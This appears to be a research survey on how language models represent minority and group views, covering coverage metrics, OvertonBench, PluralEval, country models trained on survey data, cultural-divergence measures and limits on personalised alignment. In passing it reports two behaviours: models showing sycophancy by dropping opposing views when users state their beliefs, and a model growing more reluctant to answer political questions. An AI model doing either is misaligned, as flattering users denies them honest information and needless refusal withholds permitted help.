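Coverage counts every view equally, so leaving out the 20% who want to keep current access lowers the score as much as leaving out the 50% who want broad expansion. Weighted coverage counts each view in proportion to the number of people who hold it. An answer that omits the 20% scores 67% on ordinary coverage and 80% on weighted coverage, so the weighted measure penalizes leaving out a minority view less.

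### How one person in ten can vanish

A model can match the overall frequencies well and still lose an answer, as in Wu and Bodhwani's invented case of people who split 70%, 20% and 10%. The table sets their model beside a second one, added here for comparison, which has the same total variation distance but keeps all three answers:

| | Answer A | Answer B | Answer C | Total variation distance | Jensen–Shannon distance |
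|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 70% | 20% | 10% | | |
| First model | 70% | 30% | 0% | 0.1 | 0.24 |
| Second model | 60% | 30% | 10% | 0.1 | 0.10 |

The first model never gives the answer that one person in ten would give, however often users ask. The second gives the majority answer slightly less often than people do. The Jensen–Shannon distance distinguishes the two models but doesn't show that an answer is missing, so researchers need to report the rare answers separately.

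Detecting a missing view also requires enough data. A model that gives answer C 10% of the time has about a 12% chance of never giving it in 20 answers (0.9²⁰), but only a 0.5% chance in 50. Likewise, if a survey reaches 20 members of a subgroup, there is a 12% chance that none of them holds a view shared by a tenth of the subgroup. The view is then missing from the reference data, so no measure will penalise a model for omitting it.

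### Asking people whether an answer represents them

Measuring coverage also requires a rule for deciding when a text expresses a view. If the rule is loose, one vague sentence can count as expressing several views. In *Benchmarking Overton Pluralism in LLMs*, Poole-Dayan, Wu and colleagues (2025) left this decision to the people who hold the views. For their benchmark, OvertonBench, they recruited 1,208 people in the United States, representative of the population by age, gender, ethnicity and political party. Of the 60 questions, 45 came from PRISM and covered subjects such as work, religion and family. The other 15 were political questions from Model Slant, an earlier study of perceived political bias in language models.

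Each participant received three questions. For each one, they wrote a short statement of their own view and read answers from eight models. They rated how well each answer represented their perspective, from 1 ("not at all") to 5 ("fully"). They also voted on at least ten statements by other participants.

An algorithm based on the one in Polis then grouped people who voted alike, choosing the number of groups that separated them best. Each group represents one viewpoint, and an answer covers that viewpoint if the group rates the answer at least 4 on average. A model's score is the share of viewpoints it covers, averaged over the questions.

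For example, participants held six viewpoints on gun control. An answer that satisfied only the 61% who wanted stricter laws and a 5% group with a mixed position would score 2/6, or 0.33. A second version of the score weights each viewpoint by the share of participants who held it, and would give this answer 0.66.

The table shows the results, which the team adjusted for differences in difficulty between questions:

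| Model | All questions | All questions, weighted by group size | Political questions | PRISM questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V3 | 0.417 | 0.530 | 0.219 | 0.492 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 0.404 | 0.440 | 0.309 | 0.433 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.397 | 0.519 | 0.289 | 0.433 |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.397 | 0.492 | 0.268 | 0.442 |
| o4-mini | 0.393 | 0.486 | 0.358 | 0.395 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.387 | 0.442 | 0.226 | 0.445 |
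| Llama 4 Maverick | 0.384 | 0.484 | 0.261 | 0.427 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 0.350 | 0.429 | 0.282 | 0.367 |

A typical answer failed to adequately represent about six in ten viewpoints. The differences between models are mostly small, and in the first column only Gemma differs significantly from the average. DeepSeek V3 came first on the PRISM questions and last on the political ones, so a developer can't assume that a model that represents viewpoints well on one subject will do so on another. Newer models have since replaced all eight.

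The models did not consistently favor the majority over smaller groups. An answer that satisfied only the largest group on every question would have a weighted score of 0.524, and seven of the eight models scored below that. Larger groups gave higher ratings, but the correlation between a group's size and its average rating was only 0.249, which accounts for about 6% of the variation. On the political questions, Claude 3.7 Sonnet had a lower weighted score (0.177) than unweighted score (0.226), so it often satisfied small groups while missing large ones.

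OvertonBench may make small groups look better served than they are. The algorithm found an average of seven groups on PRISM questions and nearly ten on political ones. About 60 people answered each question, so a viewpoint with 5% support rests on about three people. If the true average rating for a viewpoint were 3.6, with a standard deviation of 1.1, a sample of three people would average 4 or higher by luck roughly 30% of the time, compared with about 2% for a sample of 36. The benchmark also doesn't measure validity, so it doesn't directly penalize views that nobody holds.

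Poole-Dayan and colleagues also scored all eight models together, counting a viewpoint as covered if any of their answers satisfied the group holding it. This raised coverage to 0.687. Different models apparently satisfy different people, which supports drawing on several sources. However, taking the best of eight ratings also increases the effect of luck, and a user would have to read eight answers to benefit. A system that merges them into one answer may lose some of the gain, since only about half of the community models' comments in *Modular Pluralism* were reflected in the final answer.

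### Coverage and political neutrality

An answer can seem politically neutral and still leave out some people's views. In Model Slant, people compared pairs of answers and judged which way they leaned politically. Poole-Dayan and colleagues compared these judgments with their own coverage scores for the seven models and 15 questions that the studies share. Models with higher coverage tended to seem more slanted (the correlation between coverage and neutrality was −0.41). The model with the highest coverage on the political questions, o4-mini, ranked as the second most slanted in Model Slant.

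One explanation is that a bland, centrist answer offends few readers but also represents few of them, while an answer that details several positions may seem biased to a reader who opposes one of them. The evidence for a real trade-off is weak, because a correlation of this size among seven models can easily arise by chance. The correlation is still a reason to measure coverage directly rather than infer it from neutrality. Training a model to seem impartial may leave minorities no better represented, much as Collective Constitutional AI's public model became more reluctant to answer political questions.

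### Opinions that people posted for their own reasons

Mundada, Surana and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Language Model Pluralism through In-the-wild Crowd Discussions*, collected opinions from about 1,200 Reddit threads on subjective questions instead of using a survey, in which participants respond to the researchers' questions. Their method, PluralEval, splits the comments into single claims and groups those that make the same point. A program then checks which groups of claims a model's answer expresses.

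Coverage fell when users revealed their beliefs in the prompt. This is a form of sycophancy, the tendency of language models to agree with the user. For instance, a user who asks whether adults owe their parents financial support, and adds that of course they do, may see fewer opposing arguments than one who asks only the question. A test with neutral prompts can therefore overstate how often minority views reach people who hold the majority view and say so.

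The models also ranked opinions poorly when asked which would be most popular on Reddit. This matters for any system that relies on a model to estimate how common a view is.

PluralEval is less informative about whether rare opinions appear in answers less often than common ones. A reviewer objected that its coverage score mostly treats an opinion from a few comments like a much more popular one, and noted that Reddit's users are disproportionately male. Mundada and colleagues replied that Overton pluralism is usually defined by whether a view is present, regardless of how common it is, and agreed to describe their results as specific to Reddit. Another concern was the reliability of the program that matches claims to answers, but the team reported that a human check supported their findings.

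### Rarer perspectives in book reviews

*Evaluating Pluralism in LLMs through Latent Perspectives* (Majer, Šnajder and Tutek, 2026) provides evidence on rarity by comparing human and machine reviews of 100 books. The human reviews are from the website Goodreads and date from 2017 or earlier, so language models did not write any of them.

For each book, the researchers split 1,000 human reviews into sentences and grouped sentences with similar meanings. Each group represents an aspect, such as the pace of the plot or a dislike of the hero. They then described every review by the share of its sentences that belong to each aspect:

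p = (n₁/N, n₂/N, …, n_k/N),

where n₁ is the number of sentences about the first aspect and N is the number of sentences that belong to any aspect. A review with six sentences about the plot, three about the hero and one about the ending becomes (0.6, 0.3, 0.1). Grouping similar lists gives what the paper calls collective perspectives, which are combinations of concerns that many reviewers share.

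Five models, including GPT-4.1 mini and Llama 3.1 8B, reviewed the same books. The researchers tried a plain request, a setting that makes word choices more random, and prompts that assigned the model a different persona each time. They compared the results with human reviews kept out of the grouping step. They measured coverage separately from the Jensen–Shannon divergence, so they could distinguish a missing perspective from one that appears too seldom.

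Some combinations of model and prompt covered nearly the full range of perspectives, but the rarer perspectives still appeared less often than in human reviews. In terms of the three retention tests, a minority view could be present without being proportionate. Personas made GPT-4.1 mini's reviews less repetitive, but the reviews still resembled one another more than human reviews did.

The study cannot show what happens to the rarest opinions. Its method excludes sentences that fit no group, and these are likely to include opinions that only one or two reviewers expressed. Opinions about novels are also a limited guide to disputed moral questions, where safety training may affect the answers.

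### A human benchmark for coverage

A second sample of people won't reproduce everything the first sample wrote, so a fair test of a model compares its coverage with that of an equally large group of people. *Where Models Converge and Humans Diverge* (Yang, Wenger and So, 2026) reports this comparison for three creative tasks: inventing unusual uses for everyday objects, listing words with unrelated meanings, and writing Harry Potter fan fiction.

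Each response is a point, with similar texts close together, and each human response has a small neighbourhood around it. The radius is the median distance from a human response to its 15th nearest human neighbour. Coverage is the share of human responses that have a model response in their neighbourhood. The in-boundary rate is the share of model responses that fall in at least one human neighbourhood, so it is a rough equivalent of validity.

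In one illustration, four people each suggest a use for a rope: lassoing cattle, lassoing cows and steers, making a swing, and wearing it as a belt. A model suggests lassoing cattle, making a swing, and using the rope as a lash. It covers three of the four human suggestions, missing the belt, and two of its three suggestions match a human one.

The researchers tested five open models with between 7 and 32 billion parameters, at low and high temperature. Temperature controls how random a model's word choices are. The table gives the averages:

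| | Uses for objects | Unrelated words | Fan fiction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coverage, models at low temperature | 21% | 22% | 40% |
| Coverage, models at high temperature | 50% | 55% | 53% |
| Coverage, second human sample | 89% | 89% | 89% |
| In-boundary rate, models at low temperature | 97% | 99% | 97% |
| In-boundary rate, models at high temperature | 92% | 97% | 96% |
| In-boundary rate, second human sample | 90% | 93% | 90% |

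The models' responses fell within the human range more often than other people's did, but they covered far fewer of the human responses. When the smallest Qwen model listed uses for objects at low temperature, 99.6% of its responses fell within the human range, but they covered only 9.5% of the human responses.

Yang and colleagues ranked the human responses from most typical to most unusual and divided them into ten bands. Coverage fell towards the unusual end for both models and people, but the models fell further behind people there, so the widening gap cannot be explained only by unusual responses being harder for any sample to match. In the fan fiction, the passages that a Qwen model missed were more likely to include characters from outside the Harry Potter universe or fragmentary prose.

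The size of the gap depends on the radius within which two texts count as a match. On the task about uses of objects, the models reached 21% of the human sample's coverage with a small radius and 60% with a large one. They covered less than the human sample on every task at every radius the researchers tried. However, an unusual story does not necessarily express a minority value, and some fragmentary passages may just be careless writing.

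Each model added to the pool covered fewer new human responses than the last. The whole pool covered less than a single human sample did, even though it contained more responses. If the same holds for values, a pool of general models won't be enough to recover minority views. Models trained on a community's own texts might do better, but this experiment did not include any.

### What researchers have measured in the pluralistic designs

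The evidence on designs that keep several response modes is weaker, because researchers have tested most of them against written lists, simulated users or the judgments of another model. The table separates this evidence from comparisons with real people:

| Design | Evidence from people | Evidence from labels, simulations or model judges |
|---|---|---|
| Modular Pluralism | Survey answers; choices of the more pluralistic answer | Lists of values; GPT-4's choices; a model judge on OvertonBench's questions |
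| EthosAgents and VISPA | Survey answers; choices between pairs of answers | Lists of values |
| Small models trained to set out several views | No ratings from people who hold the views | Reference lists that a model wrote and people reviewed; a model judge on OvertonBench's questions |
| MaxMin-RLHF | None | Simulated users, with GPT-4 as the judge |
| Pairwise calibrated rewards | Vote shares on pairs of answers, but no trained policies | Automated scores in one dataset |
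| ComPO | Guesses about what a forum would upvote | GPT-4's guesses |

The survey comparisons are the strongest entries, but they provide little evidence about small groups within a population. The average distance between a model's answers and the survey responses can shrink while the model's share of a rare answer drops to zero, as in the invented 70–20–10 case. Some tests ask a model to predict a group's most common answer, which rewards it for ignoring minority views within the group.

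Checking answers against a list of values can show that an answer mentions free speech, but not that people who care about free speech would feel represented by it. When people instead choose the more pluralistic of two answers, they judge how broad each answer seems overall, and they may not hold any of the views themselves.

OvertonBench could fill this gap, but its participants rated only ordinary models. *Overton Pluralistic Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models* uses a model judge, Gemini 2.5 Flash, to score designs such as Modular Pluralism, which scored 0.052 lower than GPT-5.4 with a plain instruction.

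That lead is too small to be conclusive, because such judges can be unreliable. Poole-Dayan and colleagues tested a related judge, Gemini 2.5 Pro, on their 15 political questions. It predicted how a participant would rate an answer from their own statement and their ratings of other answers. Its average error was 0.66 points on the five-point scale, only slightly better than the 0.70 from averaging the participant's other ratings. It also overestimated Claude 3.7 Sonnet's coverage by 0.103, about twice the difference between GPT-5.4 and Modular Pluralism.

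The team reports a rank correlation of 0.88 between the human and automated results. But they replaced human ratings with predicted scores for only one model at a time, so the other seven kept their human ratings and the ranking could not change much. Ranking all eight models by their predicted scores gives a correlation of only about 0.26 with the human ranking, so claims about minorities still need human ratings. The correlation is low mostly because the judge ranked Claude first and people ranked it seventh.

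Modular Pluralism also ran on a much weaker general model than GPT-5.4, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of the design or show whether community models would improve or worsen GPT-5.4's answers.

### A test of modular designs against a well-prompted model

A convincing test would compare two systems built on the same current general model. One would combine the model with community models, and the other would give it a carefully written prompt that asks for minority views. Both would have the same limit on answer length. People who hold each view would rate both answers without knowing which system wrote them, and would mark any positions that, as far as they know, nobody holds.

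Studying small groups would require far more participants than OvertonBench had. To find 30 people who hold a view with 5% support, researchers would have to question about 600 randomly chosen people or recruit through the communities that hold it. They would also need to test many such views. If the prompted model satisfied the holders of 40% of minority views and the modular system satisfied the holders of 50%, a study with separate samples would need about 385 views for each system to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual significance level. Having the same people rate both systems would reduce that number.

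The case for modular designs would be strong if the system with community models covered clearly more minority views with no loss of validity, and if this advantage held on new questions. A third system should replace the community models' comments with the same number of comments from the general model in different roles. If it did equally well, the benefit would come from writing several drafts rather than from anything the community models had learned. To support claims about frequencies, the researchers should also count how many answers with at least 5% support never appear in a large sample of each system's output.

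If the prompted model matched the modular system on all of this, keeping minority views in the answers would no longer be a reason to build community models. Advocates of community models would need other arguments, such as that a community controls its own data and can withdraw its model.

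## Do group-specific models resemble the people they stand for?

A model's account of a group's views may not match what the group's members think. A model made for one group can give answers close to everybody else's, or exaggerate the group's views into a caricature. Models can also get the difference between two groups backwards, giving each the other's opinions. Researchers often report one average for a whole population, which can hide all three errors.

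### How a correct total can hide wrong groups

In Wu and Bodhwani's example of two equal groups, 80% of one group and 20% of the other choose answer A, but the model gives 20% and 80%. Its errors of −60 and +60 percentage points cancel, so the total is correct even though its figure for each group is wrong. Someone who asks for their group's view will usually get the answer most of the group rejects.

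The errors can cancel even when the groups differ in size. Suppose a minority makes up 10% of the population, and 80% of the minority and 20% of the majority choose A. A model that predicts 35% for the minority and 25% for the majority still gets the total right, at 26%, because its five-point overestimate for the majority offsets its 45-point underestimate for the minority.

The next table adds two more models to the case with equal groups. All three models predict the correct even split for the whole population.

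| | First group choosing A | Second group choosing A | Distance, whole population | Distance, within each group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 80% | 20% | | |
| Flattened model | 60% | 40% | 0 | 0.2 |
| Exaggerated model | 100% | 0% | 0 | 0.2 |
| Reversed model | 20% | 80% | 0 | 0.6 |

Measuring each group separately exposes the reversed model but gives the flattened and exaggerated models the same score, although they need opposite corrections.

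### Country models trained on survey answers

In *PLURAL*, Agarwal, Shukla and colleagues (2026) trained country models on data derived from individual respondents to the Integrated Values Survey, which has nationally representative samples and covers 156,658 people in 92 countries and territories. They sorted the survey's items into 59 groups of related questions and kept the 41 about how people ought to behave or which goals are worth pursuing. They took 100 respondents from each of 20 countries, matched to the national population by sex, age and education.

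A language model then turned each person's answers into training comparisons. For each group of questions, it received the person's demographic details and answers and wrote five situations in which that person might ask an AI for advice. Each situation came with an answer the person would probably prefer and one they would probably reject. In one example, a factory worker asks whether to join an unofficial strike over dangerous conditions, and the preferred answer advises against it. A second step expanded the answers to the usual length of an assistant's replies. The released dataset has about 500,000 comparisons. (The procedure as described would give 410,000, from 2,000 people, 41 question groups and five situations each.)

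The conversion preserved much of the survey's information. A simple classifier correctly identified which of five countries a respondent came from 89.4% of the time using the survey answers and 78.0% of the time using the generated comparisons. Guessing would give 20%. The spread of values within each country also stayed close to the original. The researchers read 50 comparisons and judged 98% faithful to the respondent's answers, although they noticed mistakes, such as a cannabis shop in Japan, where marijuana is illegal.

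They then used direct preference optimisation to train a separate version of Llama 3.1 8B for India, Brazil, Japan, Malaysia and Zimbabwe. They tested the models against a different survey, GLOBE, which scores societies on nine cultural dimensions, such as assertiveness, using answers from about 17,300 middle managers. Each model responded to 900 dilemmas, such as whether to give equal bonuses or reward merit, and GPT-5 Mini scored the responses from 1 to 7. The error is the average absolute difference between the model's scores and the country's.

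Training reduced the original Llama model's error in all five countries, by 15.7% (Japan) to 27.7% (India). Telling the original model the user's country reduced it by only 1.4% to 6.3%, and none of these reductions was statistically significant. Training on Community Alignment, used as a baseline, helped moderately in India but not in Brazil. In another test for India, training on about 5,000 comparisons built from survey answers reduced the error by 18.1%, while training on a similar number built from invented personas reduced it by 7.0%. The survey therefore added information that the language model could not supply by itself. The error fell less with two Qwen models (6.7% and 6.0%), which the researchers tested only for Brazil.

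### How much variation between countries survives

The country models are far more alike than the countries are. On the nine GLOBE dimensions, the five countries' real profiles differ by an average of 0.494 points, while the trained models differ by only 0.089, so the models kept about 18% of the variation between countries. The researchers also tried supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model to reproduce the preferred answers without contrasting them with rejected ones. This kept 23% of the variation after one pass through the data and 30% after two, so at least part of the loss comes from the training method rather than the data. Greater variation does not by itself make the models more accurate.

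The same figures suggest that the five models moved mostly in the same direction. For India, training cut the error from 1.304 to 0.943, so the Indian model must have moved at least 0.36 points from the original. That is about four times the average distance between the trained models. A model trained for another country and lying 0.089 points from the Indian one would have an error for India of at most

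0.943 + 0.089 = 1.032,

which is still 21% below the original model's. Most of the 27.7% may therefore come from a shift that all the country models share rather than from anything particular to India. Researchers could check by testing each model against the other countries' profiles, much as ComPO's researchers gave their model the wrong subreddit names.

India's remaining error is also nearly twice the average distance between two of these countries. Some of that error may come from the comparison, since a given score on the 1-to-7 scale may not mean the same thing when GPT-5 Mini rates a written answer as when a manager fills in a questionnaire.

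People from three of the countries also compared the models' answers. Of the 176 evaluators, 104 chose between the country model and the original, and 72 chose between the country model and one trained on Community Alignment. The researchers asked them "Which response is more typical of values commonly held in [Country]?" The table shows the estimated probability that an evaluator chose the country model:

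| Compared with | India | Brazil | Japan | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 72% | 58% | 71% | 66% |
| Model trained on Community Alignment | 62% | 52% | not tested | 57% |

Neither Brazilian result differed significantly from an even split, nor did the overall 57%. The evaluators saw only the dilemmas on which the two models' automated scores differed most, so the preferences may be weaker on ordinary questions. The Indian and Brazilian evaluators were mostly men under 30.

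A more basic limitation is that judging what is typical of a country is different from stating one's own values. A familiar stereotype can seem typical even to people who reject it. One evaluator wrote that Japanese society stresses harmony but that they personally cared more about individual expression. The researchers also asked which answer fitted the evaluators' own values, but left out those results because they considered the sample too small to represent a population.

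### Measuring flattening and caricature separately

Chae, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Cultural Divergence Preservation*, propose a measure that distinguishes flattening from caricature. For each question q, they average the countries' answer distributions, giving every country equal weight, and then measure how far each country c lies from that average:

CD = average over all countries and questions of JS( P_c,q , average distribution for q ).

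CD stands for cultural divergence, and JS is the Jensen–Shannon divergence. They then compare the model with people:

CDP = CD of the model's answers / CD of people's answers.

A CDP of 100% means the simulated countries differ from one another as much as the real ones do. A lower figure means the simulated differences are too small, and a higher one means they are too large.

In the example with two equal groups, the flattened model has a CDP of 10% and the exaggerated one 426%, although both are equally far from the real groups. The reversed model has a perfect CDP of 100% because its groups differ by the right amount, although in the wrong direction. Chae and colleagues acknowledge this limitation. Developers therefore need to measure accuracy within each group as well as CDP. *Aligned but Flattened* (2026) similarly uses separate scores for fidelity to each group and differences between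 groups.

CDP also shrinks faster than the differences it summarises, because the divergence grows roughly with the square of the distance. When Chae and colleagues moved each country's real answers 60% of the way towards the average, 40% of each difference remained, but CDP fell to about 15%. The 18% for the PLURAL models is a ratio of distances, so it would correspond to a CDP of about 3%.

The team simulated 300 survey respondents per country with each of four open models. They used six questions from the World Values Survey for six countries and a 50-item personality test for three, which made eight combinations of model and survey. They compared three kinds of prompt:

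| What the prompt contained | Range of CDP |
|---|---|
| Only the country, with an instruction to be an average person from there | 184% to 501% |
| A short persona expanded into a character | 44% to 99% |
| A detailed profile of demographics, personality, beliefs and lifestyle | 14% to 59% |

The detailed profiles had the lowest Jensen–Shannon divergence from countries' real answers in six of the eight combinations, but they reduced the differences between countries the most in all eight. A developer who chose a prompt by divergence, the usual measure, would often pick the one that removed the most variation. This can happen because the models' errors were much larger than the differences between countries. On the World Values Survey questions, giving every country the same average distribution would produce an error only 9% as large as the models' typical error.

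The prompts probably caused part of both distortions. If 300 simulated respondents are all told to be the average Kenyan, they will tend to give the same answer, which exaggerates Kenya's difference from Germany. The detailed profiles took religion, politics and core values from the same fixed list for every country, so simulated Kenyans and Germans began with similar beliefs. The results therefore do not show that detailed descriptions always reduce the differences between groups. Profiles taken from real respondents in each country might do better.

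### Reactions and approval in online communities

Surveys record what people think about fixed questions, but a community's character also shows in how it responds to new events. *HANDLE WITH CARE* (Wen, Lim and Ma, 2026) tested whether models can reproduce those responses. Its benchmark, CARE, contains 9,947 highly upvoted comments from 207 subreddits on 2,166 news articles about COVID-19 in 2020. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview wrote comments on the same articles, and GPT-5 labelled the tone of both sets of comments.

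Naming the subreddit made the models better at reproducing broad profiles, such as which communities were more negative overall. It helped much less with individual articles. The table shows how often the simulated comment's attitude (positive, negative, or neutral or mixed) matched the community's:

| Information in the prompt | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview |
|---|---|---|
| Article only | 63% | 59% |
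| Article and subreddit name | 62% | 63% |
| Name, self-description and an instruction to reason about the community's values | 60% | 62% |

For comparison, the most upvoted real comment matched the community's attitude 68% of the time, and a tone picked at random matched 40% of the time.

The models' use of sarcasm is another example, like the reversed groups, of how an overall profile can become more accurate while the individual reactions become less accurate. About 22% of the real comments were sarcastic. Gemini 2.5 Pro's rate fell from 37% when it saw only the article to 22% with the fullest prompt. But the proportion of its comments whose tone matched any of the real reactions also fell, from 36% to 31%.

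The effect also varied between communities. With the fullest prompt, Gemini 2.5 Pro matched the tone of 71 subreddits better than it did with the article alone, and matched 103 worse. Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview matched 88 better and 88 worse. The prompts changed the answers but did not reliably make them more faithful. However, each subreddit had only about ten articles, so many of these changes could be due to chance. Wen and colleagues do not say which kinds of community were matched better or worse.

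In *VASTU*, Goyal, Zhan and colleagues (2026) tested models on an easier task, recognising comments that a community already liked. They collected 75,000 comments from 15 subreddits. Half had scores in the top 5% for their subreddit, and half in the bottom 70%. They measured performance by AUROC, the probability that a system ranks a randomly chosen high-scoring comment above a low-scoring one. Random guessing gives an AUROC of 0.5.

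| System | AUROC |
|---|---|
| GPT-4o, given the subreddit's description and the preceding comment | 0.62 |
| Gemma 3 4B, trained on the task and given the same context | 0.71 |
| ModernBERT, a small text classifier, trained on all 15 communities together | 0.73 |
| ModernBERT, trained separately for each community | 0.74 |

Training on votes worked much better than describing the community in a prompt. This supports one argument for community models, that a general model may not know what a community values. But training ModernBERT separately for each community added only 0.01 to the result of a single shared classifier, so most of the benefit came from the votes rather than from separating the communities.

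With simple prompts, the language models missed over 80% of the comments that communities had rated highly. GPT-4o often rejected short, funny or casually profane comments because it treated effort and politeness as signs of quality. The wording of the task may also have contributed, because the researchers asked whether a comment was in the top 5% when half of the test comments qualified. A model that applied the 5% figure literally would answer no almost every time.

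The comments in VASTU date from 2016 and 2017, and stronger models now exist than the ones Goyal and colleagues prompted. A comment's score also depends on when it appeared and how many people saw it. Even so, the result weakens the evidence for ComPO, which relied largely on GPT-4's predictions of which answer a subreddit would upvote.

### Communities that straddle borders

Country models assume that each community belongs to one country. Sun, Chen and Jiang (2026), in *Knowing Is Not Telling*, studied nine ethnic communities that live on both sides of China's southwestern border, including the Hani, known in Thailand as the Akha. They put 11 open questions about each community to GPT-5.1 and DeepSeek-V3.2, in English and Chinese. They also asked a separate yes-or-no question about the cross-border fact behind each open question.

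About a third of the open answers (130 of 396) reduced the community to a single national identity in at least one of five ways, such as presenting it only as a Chinese minority. The rate ranged from 10.1% for GPT-5.1 in English to 62.6% for DeepSeek-V3.2 in Chinese. Both models did this more often in Chinese.

Missing knowledge did not explain the pattern. Sun and colleagues had a language model score each answer from 4 to 12 for how well it represented the community's cross-border identity. Answers averaged 8.50 when the model got the related fact right and 8.35 when it did not. This difference was not statistically significant, and the researchers found no significant relationship in three other models either. In one case, a model confirmed that the Hani in China and the Akha in Thailand share a culture, then denied any cross-border connection when asked an open question about that culture.

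Annotators with ties to the communities scored 144 of the answers, and their scores agreed fairly well with the language model's. The researchers at first accepted either community membership or training in ethnology, but later required both because members did not always know about their community's ties across the border. Membership alone may therefore not qualify someone to judge every claim about a group.

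All nine communities have an official category in China's system of ethnic classification. This gives a model a ready-made national description, so the results may not apply to communities without one. The study also tested general models rather than models built for particular groups. Country models could make the problem worse, because a router would divide users by country, sending an Akha user in Thailand to a Thai model and a Hani user in China to a Chinese one.

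### Minorities within groups

Minorities within a group are the hardest people for these designs to represent, partly because the samples are small. PLURAL's 100 respondents per country are enough to match the population's mix of sex, age and education, but two sexes, four age bands and three levels of education make 24 combinations, with about four people in each. On an evenly divided question, the margin of error for four people is nearly 50 percentage points either way, so the data are almost useless for estimating the views of people in that combination. A survey of 1,200 people would have about 50 per combination, which would reduce the margin to about 14 points.

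Accuracy on several broad groups does not guarantee accuracy where they overlap. Suppose older women and younger men all choose A, younger women and older men all choose B, and the four groups are equal in size. Half of each gender and half of each age group then choose A. A model that predicts an even split for everyone is right about each gender and each age group but wrong about all four combinations. Overlap also makes it harder to combine group models. If young people, Catholics and women each had their own model, weighting the models by population would count a young Catholic woman three times.

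Even with good data, a group model can favour the majority within its group, just as pooled training favours the majority of the whole population. A country model trained on everyone's comparisons, for example, favours the answers that suit most of the country. PLURAL's training used a β of 0.1, the setting at which, in the earlier calculation, a view held by nearly a third of people appeared in only one answer in 760. Real training stops short of that theoretical result, and the personal details in PLURAL's training prompts may help the model tell some respondents apart. But the test compared each model only with its country's average, so it could not show whether minority views within the country had disappeared.

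A group model can make a person worse off than a general model would. Suppose a fifth of a religious community holds secular views on marriage, as most people in the country do. A general model would often express those members' views. If a router sends them to their community's model instead, they are in the minority, and training may make their views even rarer in the model's responses than in the community.

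### Keeping individual answers and pooling estimates

One remedy is to keep each person's answers linked together instead of storing only group averages. Researchers can then regroup people, check combinations of attributes and look for people who disagree with their group. PLURAL provides profiles of individual participants, so others could use it this way. Wu and Bodhwani recommend respondent-level evidence where access, privacy and licensing allow. Privacy is a constraint for small minorities because a few linked answers may identify someone. Linked data also cannot make up for having too few members of a group in the sample.

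Researchers can reduce the effect of small samples through partial pooling, which combines a subgroup's own answers with those of a wider group. A simple version is

estimate = w × subgroup's share + (1 − w) × wider group's share, where w = n / (n + k).

Here n is the number of people sampled from the subgroup, and k controls how strongly the estimate leans on the wider group. Suppose that six of eight sampled members choose A, compared with 30% of the wider group. Eight people are too few to rely on, since the subgroup's true share could plausibly be anywhere from about 35% to 97%. With k = 24, w is 0.25, and the estimate is

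0.25 × 75% + 0.75 × 30% = 41%.

If the researchers had sampled 72 members and found the same 75%, w would be 0.75 and the estimate about 64%.

Pooling makes estimates more stable, but by design it pulls the estimates for small groups toward those of the wider group. In the example, three-quarters of the sampled members chose A, yet the estimate puts A in the minority. The method is safest when the subgroup resembles the wider group and riskiest for a small community with unusual values, which is often the kind that group-specific models should protect. Researchers can reduce this risk by pooling a subgroup with similar communities instead of the whole country, if they have evidence that the communities are similar.

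Wu and Bodhwani want researchers to state such assumptions, report the size of each group and check whether finer groups predict new answers better than broad ones. If finer groups don't predict better, a developer has little reason to offer a model under the subgroup's name, because its users would mostly get the wider group's opinions without any way of knowing it.

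## Who sets the limits, and what separate behaviours cost

A model that matched a group perfectly would also reproduce the group's prejudices and mistakes, so somebody has to decide which behaviours no community may change. Three invented cases show why one rule is unlikely to be enough:

- An online forum wants its model to describe a neighbouring ethnic group as dirty and dishonest, and nearly every member agrees.
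- The elders of a congregation want its model to treat divorce as forbidden and to withhold advice on how to get one. A fifth of the members disagree.
- A community teaches that prayer and fasting cure diabetes, and wants its model to recommend them instead of insulin.

The people the forum insults never use its model. LaCroix distinguishes a system's shareholders, on whose behalf it acts, from its stakeholders, whom it affects. The forum's targets are only stakeholders, so a vote among users can't protect them, while in the congregation the harm falls on members. In the diabetes case, an assistant can respect a person's religious reasons for refusing insulin, but those reasons don't change what happens to someone with type 1 diabetes who goes without it.

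### Bounds on personalised alignment

Kirk, Vidgen and colleagues (2024), in *The Benefits, Risks and Bounds of Personalising the Alignment*, propose three tiers of limits for models that adapt to each user. Law is the top tier, and it rules out content such as child abuse material and incitement to genocide. Below it, each organisation that provides a model decides about behaviour that is legal but risky or disputed. Users control the rest, such as reading level, style and what the model remembers. A lower tier can't permit what a higher one forbids, so

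what users may adjust = what the model can do ∩ what the law permits ∩ what the provider permits,

where ∩ means the overlap.

Providers may set different limits. One might let users align a model with far-left or far-right values, while another might allow only centrist positions. Where the forum's insults are legal, the provider decides whether to allow them. Kirk and colleagues include profit among the motives that may guide that decision.

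The scheme covers individuals and has no tier for communities, although Kirk and colleagues expect many of the same risks from models that serve small communities. It isn't obvious whether a community's rules should rank above or below its members' choices. Ranking them above would let the elders bind dissenters on divorce, while ranking them below would let any member set them aside, so the community would control only the default. The second arrangement seems better, because the congregation still gets a model that reflects its teaching and no member is bound by it. Enforcement is also difficult, and *Personalisation within bounds* (2023), an earlier version of the paper, lists it among the remaining challenges.

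### Fixed limits set by the developer

A developer can apply a limit at once to every version that depends on its general model. A rule against dehumanising an ethnic group, for example, covers the forum's model and all the others, including those in countries with weak courts. Members of that group are protected without first having to persuade others in the forum.

OpenAI publishes its limits in the Model Spec, which describes how its models should behave. *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* announced the latest version on 29 October 2026. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) reports that OpenAI sets the limits, developers direct their own applications within them, and users direct the model's work within both.

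Each rule has a level of authority. Neither developers nor users can override root-level rules. A user can override a user-level principle by saying so, and context alone can outweigh a guideline. OpenAI's earlier post *our approach to the model spec* illustrates the difference with two requests. The model should refuse to help make a bomb whatever the user says, but should generally agree to insult a user who asks for a roast. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) already separated root-level rules from defaults.

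A congregation that built an assistant on OpenAI's models would count as a developer. Its elders could tell the assistant to answer from the congregation's perspective, and members could direct it only within the limits of that instruction. Protection for members who dissent would therefore depend on OpenAI's rules.

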